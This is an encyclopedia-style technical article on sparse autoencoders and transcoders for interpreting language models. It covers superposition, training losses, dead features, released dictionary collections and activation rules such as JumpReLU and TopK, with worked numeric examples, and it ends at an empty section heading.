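# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for finding nameable features in neural networks

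## Background: activations, neurons and directions

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. A language model computes with long lists of unlabelled numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites one such list as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal terminology. A transcoder uses the same kind of set to imitate one step of the model's computation.

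### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a starting list of numbers for each token. A stack of layers then updates these lists, and the model turns the last token's final list into a score for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

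A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer on this fact. The running total is the residual stream, and after layer L it equals

starting vector + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer L).

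Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. If "river" comes shortly before "bank", attention can copy information about the river into the vector for "bank". The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, processes each token separately using units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The classic choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron's output then scales its own vector, and the MLP layer adds these scaled vectors to the stream.

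An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

### Why researchers looked beyond single neurons

Neurons were the obvious place to start looking for nameable features, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In the residual stream, one could rotate every vector, rotate the weights of every layer to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is at least some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something in particular, but no reason to expect this of a single entry in the residual stream.

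Researchers have found neurons in the Pythia models, a family of open language models, that each detect one recognizable thing, such as French text or program code. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

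The opposite problem, perhaps a worse one, is that a model may represent something clearly without any single neuron responding specifically to it, so inspecting neurons one at a time would miss it. Bricken and colleagues looked for an Arabic-script neuron in the same small model by checking the twenty pieces of text that activated each neuron most. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its twenty, and it had one Arabic example and eighteen English ones. Yet a weighted combination of neurons, with sizeable weights on 27 of them, tracked Arabic script well. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this combination was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active.

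A weighted combination of neurons is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and directions became the new unit of study. (The case against neurons may have been overstated, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred of them can control a model's subject-verb agreement.)

### Superposition

Why would a model spread Arabic script over dozens of neurons? One answer is that it has more concepts to store than it has room for. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked this idea out in detail. Let x be an activation vector with m entries. The superposition hypothesis is that

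x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where each w is a fixed direction that stands for one concept, each a is the strength of that concept on the current token, n is larger than m, and nearly all of the a's are zero on any given token.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. With more than m, some must overlap. A small case from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, is enough to see what follows. Take a layer with two neurons, and three concepts: French, poetry and code. Give each concept an arrow of length one in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

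- French = (1, 0)
- poetry = (−0.5, 0.87)
- code = (−0.5, −0.87)

The horizontal neuron now responds to all three concepts, positively or negatively, and the vertical neuron responds to two. Both neurons are polysemantic, even though the three concepts have distinct directions.

We read a concept back by taking the dot product of x with the concept's direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the products) and applying a ReLU. Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −0.5, and this overlap produces the results below.

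| What is active | x | Readings: French, poetry, code | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French at 1, poetry at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French at 1, poetry at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers the strength of a single active concept exactly. Two active concepts interfere. At equal strength, the decoder reads each at half its true value, and if one is much weaker than the other, it reads the weaker one as zero. A decoder designed for at most two active concepts could solve for both strengths exactly. No decoder can recover the strengths in the last row, because three equally strong concepts cancel and leave the same vector as no concepts at all.

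How well this works depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose each of the three is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Then two or more coincide on about 0.03% of tokens, or about one in a hundred of the tokens where any of them is active, so the model can represent a third concept with only occasional mistakes. If each were active on half of all tokens, two or more would coincide half the time, and mistakes would be frequent.

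Spaces with more dimensions can hold many more directions with little overlap. Among three directions in a plane, the largest overlap between any two is at least 0.5. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues review puts this lower limit at only about 0.04. If small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These overlaps still add up when many concepts are active at once, so sparsity is still needed.

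Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements during training. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial quantities, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then rebuild them with a ReLU. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

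Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition. If two concepts lie at right angles, each on its own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts, even though the directions still do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss (the training penalty for poor predictions) is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron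 even without superposition. Accordingly, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and not an established fact.

### Two contested assumptions

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders rely on this picture's assumptions that concepts are directions and that few of them are active at once. Researchers dispute both assumptions.

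The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts are directions. A decent argument for it is that every neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, while most other formats would take more work to decode. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that networks represent everything they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some things that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though many concepts are close enough to directions for practical purposes.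 The weak version has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that it is hard to see what would refute it.

Whether researchers find a direction for a concept can depend on how they define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to activation vectors with labelled examples, to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece. The probes were 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers instead labelled the pieces "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. This result is encouraging for the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, but it also means that the hypothesis's defenders can always respond to a failed search by saying that the researchers looked for the wrong concept.

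The assumption that few concepts are active at once is plausible for something like Arabic script, which is absent from nearly all text in the training data. It is less plausible for a token's position or part of speech, which every token has. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied the many units of trained sparse autoencoders that are active very often. To test whether these units were an accident of training, the researchers removed the part of the activation space that the units occupy and trained new autoencoders on what remained. If training were the cause, frequently active units should have reappeared, but they mostly did not. Some of the original units tracked position and part of speech. So at least part of the information in the residual stream is not sparse, and a method that enforces sparsity has to represent that part too.

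A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary, the full set of its learned units, whether or not the model's concepts are sparse directions, so getting a dictionary doesn't show that they are.

### From sparse coding to the 2023 papers

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. Neuroscientists had proposed by the 1960s that brains represent the world with a few active units out of many, and in 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field found that a sparse code learned from natural images resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Yun and colleagues applied the same family of methods to the residual streams of a transformer in 2021, and Sharkey and colleagues followed with sparse autoencoders. Two papers in the autumn of 2023 then set off the current wave of work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart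 and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of two Pythia models. By an automated score, the learned directions were on average easier to describe than single neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, although the advantage shrank to almost nothing in the final layer. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a one-layer model that broke the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 learned units. They chose a fairly weak algorithm because they worried that a stronger one might find structure that the model itself cannot access.

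### Features, concepts and three questions

Many papers use "feature" both for what a sparse autoencoder learns and for what the model supposedly represents, which assumes that the two are the same. In the stricter sense, a feature is one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. A concept is a property of the text, or a variable that the model itself uses, and a feature may or may not stand for one. As Barez and colleagues point out, a concept need not have a name in English. The Arabic-script combination above is a feature, and even this good example does not match its concept exactly, because it did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature fired instead.

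One might want to know three things about a labelled feature, each requiring different evidence. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

A label such as "Arabic script" is a prediction about when a feature will be active, and researchers can test it on new text, including text chosen to prove it wrong.

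A good label for a feature does not show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues review a proof that suitable random networks, even without training, contain readable signals for every pair of inputs that are on together. A network can therefore contain information that it does not use. To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the proposed explanation predicts.

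Whether a feature is useful depends on the task and on the available alternatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features for the language of a text. Strengthening these features can help make a model answer in French, while removing them is better for a search engine that works across languages. A feature may also be useful for controlling a model even if the accepted explanation of its role in the computation is wrong.

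## How a sparse autoencoder is trained on the residual stream

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from a trained language model, whose weights stay fixed. They choose one layer, run the model over a large body of text, and record the residual stream at that layer for every token. These unlabeled activation vectors are the entire training set. Researchers don't use the text again until they want to interpret the SAE's features.

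### Collecting the vectors

Researchers choose the layer mostly by judgement. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time, because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, late enough for the stream to hold a lot of information but before it mostly concerns the next token. More recent projects tend to avoid the choice by training a separate SAE for every layer.

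The text used to train an SAE usually resembles the language model's own training data. For the chat models in *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took prompts from public chat datasets, had the models answer them, and trained SAEs on the vectors from those conversations. They started from SAEs they had already trained on the base models, which saved time.

To prepare the vectors for training, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, dropped the vectors for the markers at the start and end of a text, shuffled the rest in groups of about a million, and multiplied them all by one fixed number so that their average squared length was 1. Without this rescaling, training settings that suit one layer would fail at another, because raw lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers. The Qwen team at Alibaba, in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), also removed vectors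 of extreme length, which often came from the first token of a text and would have destabilised the squared error.

The activation vectors for eight billion tokens from a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, take up about 100 tebibytes of disk space. Lieberum and colleagues stored the vectors because they calculated that keeping them for weeks was at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again.

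### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be one of these vectors, and suppose the SAE has n features, usually many more than x has entries. Feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ. The encoder computes how active the feature is on x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds x by scaling each decoder vector by its feature's activation and adding the results to a constant vector c:

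x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Apart from the constant, this reconstruction is the sum in the superposition hypothesis, with learned directions in place of the model's hypothesized ones. A feature's decoder vector is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Its encoder vector only has to detect when the feature is needed, and if several directions overlap, the best detector for one of them may tilt away from the others. That is a reason to learn the encoder and decoder vectors separately, although they often start out pointing the same way.

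Training minimises a loss with two terms, here in the basic form that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is λ times the L1 norm of the activations, which is their sum, since the ReLU leaves none of them negative. Researchers set λ by hand. A higher value leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse, and a lower value does the reverse. With λ at zero, an SAE with twice as many features as dimensions could copy every vector exactly without learning anything about the model, by using one feature for the positive values of each entry and another for the negative values.

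The loss as written lets training lower the penalty without making fewer features active. If a feature's activation halves and its decoder vector doubles in length, the reconstruction stays the same but its penalty halves. Repeating this could bring the total penalty close to zero. Lieberum and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 after each update. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary but multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, so shrinking the activation and lengthening the vector no longer lowers the penalty. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the choice changes the scale of the activations, so an activation of 5 in one SAE may not mean the same as a 5 in another.

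The L1 penalty has drawbacks, and most recent SAEs limit the number of active features in other ways, but the rest of the training procedure is much the same.

### One pass with numbers

In this example, the three arrows that stood for French, poetry and code, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each serve as both the encoder and decoder vector of a feature. Every encoder bias is −0.2, the constant c is zero and λ is 0.1. The input is x = (1, 0.2).

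| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | After adding the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.33 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.67 | −0.87 | 0 |

Only the first feature fires, so the reconstruction is 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0). It misses x by (0.2, 0.2), which gives a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the total loss is 0.16.

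The update moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A small increase in f₁ would reduce the squared error four times as fast as it would raise the penalty, so the encoder weights change to make feature 1 fire more strongly. Feature 1's decoder vector turns towards the part of x missing from the reconstruction. With a step size of 0.1 and c left at zero, f₁ rises to 0.86 on the same input, the decoder vector tilts upward by almost two degrees, and the loss falls to about 0.135.

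If the directions stayed fixed, the best value of f₁ would be 0.95, even though the first entry of x is 1. The L1 penalty causes this gap by making active features fire too weakly. Features 2 and 3 receive no update because they were inactive, and small changes to their weights would not have changed the loss. This is harmless for one input, but a feature that is inactive on every input can never improve.

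In practice, training averages each update over a batch of vectors. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096, so an SAE trained on 8 billion tokens received about two million updates. They report 45 milliseconds per batch for a dictionary of 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPU chips, or about a day per SAE.

### Measuring the result

L0 is the average number of features active per token. In the pass above it was 1.

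Explained variance measures how close the SAE's reconstructions are to the original vectors, compared with a baseline that always predicts the average vector. If the SAE's squared error is 20% of the baseline's, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.2 and the explained variance is 80%.

The squared error weights every direction equally, although the language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly use others. Researchers therefore also run the model on new text, replace x with its reconstruction x̂ at the chosen layer, and measure how much the next-token loss rises when the later layers use x̂. This replacement removes the error term, x − x̂.

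A rise in loss is hard to judge by itself, so many papers have reported the "loss recovered", a scale on which 0% is the damage from setting the whole vector to zero and 100% is no damage. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when the stream is zeroed, and is 2.2 with the reconstruction. The score is then 98%, but a difference of 0.2 can separate one generation of language models from the next. Their largest SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet a language model would need only 10% of GPT-4's training compute to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in. I would argue that the compute comparison, which makes the SAE look much worse, is also much more informative.

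L0 and reconstruction quality pull against each other, and dictionary width affects both. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs that predicts the unexplained share of variance from the number of features and the number active per token. It gives these values for SAEs trained until they stop improving:

| Features in the dictionary | 32 active per token | 128 active per token |
|---|---|---|
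| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

The last row is an extrapolation, but the fit was clearly better with such a floor than without one. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the residual stream may be noise or have structure other than sparse directions.

Reconstruction error and L0 can show that a dictionary is bad, but even perfect scores on both cannot establish that it is good. With unlimited features, an SAE could assign one to every possible vector and reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1. Its dictionary would then be a list of the inputs, with no structure in it.

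### Choosing the width

Sparse autoencoders in current use have from about 16,000 to about a million features. The dictionaries for the standard models in *Qwen-Scope* have 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, a ratio based more on convention than on evidence.

Wider autoencoders take much more compute to train. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. By that rule, going from 131,072 features to 16.8 million (128 times as many) takes about 23 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about 128 times as much compute to process, so the total compute is around 3,000 times as large. In the table above, this increase in width reduces unexplained variance from 34% to 23%. Larger language models also need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

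Templeton and colleagues looked for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between more features and longer training. As the budget grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They judged this by training loss, but say they have little confidence that it is the right measure. A wider dictionary has more directions available to reconstruct each vector, so its error should fall whether or not the extra features mean anything. There is probably no correct width, and n is not an estimate of how many concepts the model has.

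### Dead features

Some features stop firing. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, as do Gao and colleagues. On Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of features were dead in the 1-million-feature dictionary, 35% in the 4-million-feature dictionary, and 65% in the 34-million-feature dictionary, which therefore had about 12 million working features. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no steps to prevent it.

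Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on different networks. They found almost no dead features on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% of features were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to the average activation vector. In the worked pass, suppose that every input had an extra 10 in its first entry. Feature 1 would then fire on every input, while features 2 and 3 would start training about 5 below zero and never fire, whatever the rest of the input contained.

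Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of the average vector divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For a sample of 100,000 inputs, they derive that the share of features that can never get past the ReLU at the start of training is

Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1 this is about one feature in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%. SAEs that keep only the few strongest features on each input do worse still, because the features that line up with the average vector win every time. On AlphaFold3, 98% of features in such SAEs were dead at the start. Subtracting the average vector from every input first cut this to under 5%.

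Other remedies act during training:

- **Resampling** gives dead features a fresh start. In the version that *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) sets out, the algorithm picks random inputs, computes their error terms, and points one dead feature along each. In the worked pass the error term was (0.2, 0.2), so a dead feature would restart at 45 degrees.
- **An auxiliary loss** gives dead features a task. Gao and colleagues have the SAE predict the error term using only dead features, typically the 512 with the strongest signals, and add the squared error of that prediction to the main loss with a weight of 1/32. This adds about 10% to the cost.
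- **Matched starting weights** set each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector at the outset. With this and the auxiliary loss, only 7% of the 16 million features in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE were dead.

These measures mostly work for language models. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that without the auxiliary loss, 61 to 83% of a standard SAE's features were dead at three layers of Qwen3-8B, compared with close to none in the main runs that used it. On the worst protein and vision models, Simon and colleagues could not get the share of dead features below 75% even with the auxiliary loss. The loss helps features that fire too weakly to be selected, but does little for those that a large average vector keeps below zero.

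### Residual stream, attention output or MLP output

Researchers also use this procedure to train SAEs on other vectors inside the model, such as the outputs of attention and MLP layers. The residual stream after layer 12 contains everything the first twelve layers have written. A French feature there indicates that information about French is present, but any of those layers may have supplied it. A French feature in the MLP output of layer 12 describes what that MLP layer added.

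Templeton and colleagues preferred the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute. They also worried that several layers might build up one concept together, so that each layer's output would show only part of it.

A drawback of using the residual stream is that reconstruction errors there harm the model's predictions more. Lieberum and colleagues found that next-token loss rose more with residual-stream SAEs than with SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, even though the explained variance was similar. They suggest this is probably because all later layers depend on the stream, whereas a single attention or MLP output is a small addition to it, so a large error in that output is still a small error in the total. McDougall and colleagues saw the same pattern in the newer Gemma 3 models.

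He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different order in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with attention outputs doing worst. They suggest, but did not test, that attention carries information about context that is harder to reconstruct. The results may not conflict, because they used chat models and recorded the attention output after its final linear step, slightly later than the Google teams did.

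Their results are also a good reason not to rank sites by explained variance. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, the MLP SAEs explained notably less variance than the attention SAEs, yet the model performed better with the MLP reconstructions spliced in than with the attention reconstructions. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions.

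### From two private models to open dictionaries

In 2023 it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model. Two projects in spring 2024 showed that they could at least be trained on one. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active per token and at least 65% of the variance explained. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Both language models were proprietary, so outsiders could do little with the results.

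Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released that summer, was the first big open collection. It has more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. Most were trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens, and the widest on 16 billion. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and, by Google DeepMind's (2024) comparison, about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B. Three larger or newer collections have followed.

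| Collection | Language models | Sites | Features per dictionary | L0 | Data and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All three, every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | Text like Gemma 3's training data; about 110 petabytes stored |
| *Qwen-Scope*, May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters | Residual stream, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | Qwen's in-house training data |
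| He and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | All three, every layer (8B: residual stream, first nine layers) | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 | 5, 7 and 9 billion tokens of public educational text; 14 GPUs |

The storage figure comes from Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which also gives a total of over a trillion trained parameters. Both totals include transcoders and dictionaries that span several layers. He and colleagues had not yet published their weights when their paper appeared, but promised to do so within months.

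Counts of "millions of features" can refer to one dictionary or to a total over many. The 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet belong to one dictionary for one layer. Gemma Scope's 30 million are a total over all its dictionaries, and Lieberum and colleagues say that many of them probably overlap. The count in He and colleagues' title is also a total. With three sites in each of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers and 65,000 features per site, there are already about 5.5 million.

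A small laboratory can now train a single SAE. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 500 million tokens and one GPU for each. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), training an equally wide dictionary for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B took 116 GPU-hours, or 29 hours on four Nvidia A100s.

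## Rules for keeping few features active

The L1 penalty grows with how strongly an SAE's features fire, but researchers want to limit how many fire at once. They use the penalty because the number of active features is hard to train on directly. That number changes in jumps, so its gradient (the slope used to decide which way to move each weight) is zero almost everywhere. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several rules that avoid this problem.

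### Shrinkage

Take one feature with a decoder vector of length 1, on an input where its true strength is a. If the SAE gives it an activation of b, its share of the loss is

(a − b)² + λb

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = a − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the SAE gives 0.95 for a true strength of 1, as in the worked pass above. The penalty subtracts the same λ/2 from every active feature, a bias called shrinkage, so it lowers a true strength of 10 by 0.5% and a true strength of 0.1 by 50%.

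In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured shrinkage in trained SAEs and found that it grew with λ. To test whether they could correct it by rescaling the activations after training, they froze the directions of a trained SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction only a little, leaving most of the gap to gated SAEs. The L1 penalty therefore seems to produce worse directions as well as weaker activations.

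Another problem with the ReLU is that the bias affects both whether a feature fires and how strongly. Because feature directions overlap, a feature's dot product might be 0.2 on inputs where its concept is absent. A bias of −0.2 keeps the feature at zero on those inputs, but it also lowers the feature's activation by 0.2 when the concept is present.

### Gated SAEs and JumpReLU

The same paper introduced Gated SAEs, which make these two decisions separately. Feature i fires only if

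eᵢ · x + gᵢ > 0

and its activation is then

fᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ(eᵢ · x) + bᵢ)

Here gᵢ is a separate bias for the gate and rᵢ is a learned scale. Both steps use the same encoder vector, so the design adds only two numbers per feature.

An on-off gate has no useful gradient either. The training loss therefore applies the L1 penalty to the gate signals, eᵢ · x + gᵢ, wherever they are positive. To stop the penalty from pushing them all to zero, the loss also includes the error of an extra reconstruction that uses the gate signals as activations. The penalty may still shrink the gate signals, but this matters less because they do not set the strength of the final activation.

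The extra reconstruction adds 50% to the compute for each update, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features. Gated SAEs still had a better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction at every site tested, in three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. At many sites, gated SAEs needed half as many active features for the same loss recovered. Human raters, who did not know which method had produced each feature, found features from the two methods about equally interpretable.

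A Gated SAE is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold. If z = rᵢ(eᵢ · x) + bᵢ, the gate opens exactly when z is greater than bᵢ − rᵢgᵢ. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the gate and learned the threshold itself. In their JumpReLU SAE, z is again eᵢ · x + bᵢ, and

fᵢ = z if z > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

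In the earlier example of a single feature with true strength a, keeping the feature at full strength adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds a², so the best threshold is √λ. With λ at 0.1, the SAE drops the feature when its strength is below about 0.32 and otherwise outputs the full value.

Learning θᵢ takes a trick. On any one input, a tiny change in the threshold almost never changes whether the feature fires, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change, because a few values of z lie between the old threshold and the new one. Its slope is

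(average error added by dropping the feature at the threshold − λ) × (how densely values of z are packed around the threshold)

If dropping a feature would add less error than the penalty λ it removes, training raises the feature's threshold θᵢ. Training estimates the slope of the loss with respect to θᵢ from a batch, using only values of the pre-activation z in a narrow window around θᵢ. A narrower window reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier. The other weights receive no gradient from the penalty, so they learn only to reconstruct, which avoids shrinking the feature activations.

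JumpReLU needs no extra reconstruction, but it adds two settings, the width of the window and the starting threshold. Its main inconvenience is that λ determines L0 only indirectly, so researchers may have to train several SAEs to get the L0 they want. The paper offers a variant that penalises the distance from a target L0. Compared with Gated SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs also have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens. These features tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a 131,000-feature dictionary.

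### TopK and BatchTopK

The GPT-4 autoencoders in the previous section used a simpler rule, TopK. The SAE computes z for every feature, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Researchers set L0 directly by choosing k, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty, which would shrink the activations. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues held the decoder and the choice of active features fixed and searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. These were larger on average than the encoder's own activations for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs.

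TopK SAEs need the auxiliary loss to keep features alive, and finding the largest values takes extra computation. TopK SAEs also adapt to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became much worse. Adding the error of a second reconstruction, with four times as many active features, to the training loss fixed this but made results at the original k slightly worse.

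The bigger drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, whether it is a rare technical term or a comma. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this is probably not ideal and that it would be better to set only the average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by keeping the B × k largest values across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens get more than k features and others fewer. In one of the paper's SAEs, the number of features per token ranged from 1 to more than 80. The marker at the start of a text, which carries little information, got very few.

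BatchTopK makes a token's features depend on the other tokens in its batch, which would be unacceptable when researchers use the SAE to study a particular text. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, calculated by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. BatchTopK is then a JumpReLU with one threshold shared by all features.

### Four rules on the same numbers

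Suppose an SAE has five features and a batch contains two tokens, A and B. The table applies each rule to the same values of z. The JumpReLU thresholds are 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and k is 2.

| Rule | Token A | Token B | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (values of z) | 1.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, −0.4 | 0.1, 0.7, −0.2, 0.3, −0.6 | |
| ReLU | 1.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.7, 0, 0.3, 0 | 3.5 |
| JumpReLU | 1.5, 0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0 | 1.5 |
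| TopK | 1.5, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.7, 0, 0.3, 0 | 2 |
| BatchTopK | 1.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

ReLU keeps the values of 0.1, which are probably interference. On token B, JumpReLU drops a 0.7 and keeps a 0.3, because each feature has its own threshold. TopK drops the 0.6 on token A but keeps the weaker 0.3 on token B, because it keeps the same number of features for every token. BatchTopK keeps three features for A and one for B. If the fixed threshold it uses later is 0.55, each token keeps the same features as before, and a token whose values are all below 0.55 keeps none.

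In practice each rule also changes what the encoder learns, so real SAEs would not share the same values of z.

### Matryoshka SAEs

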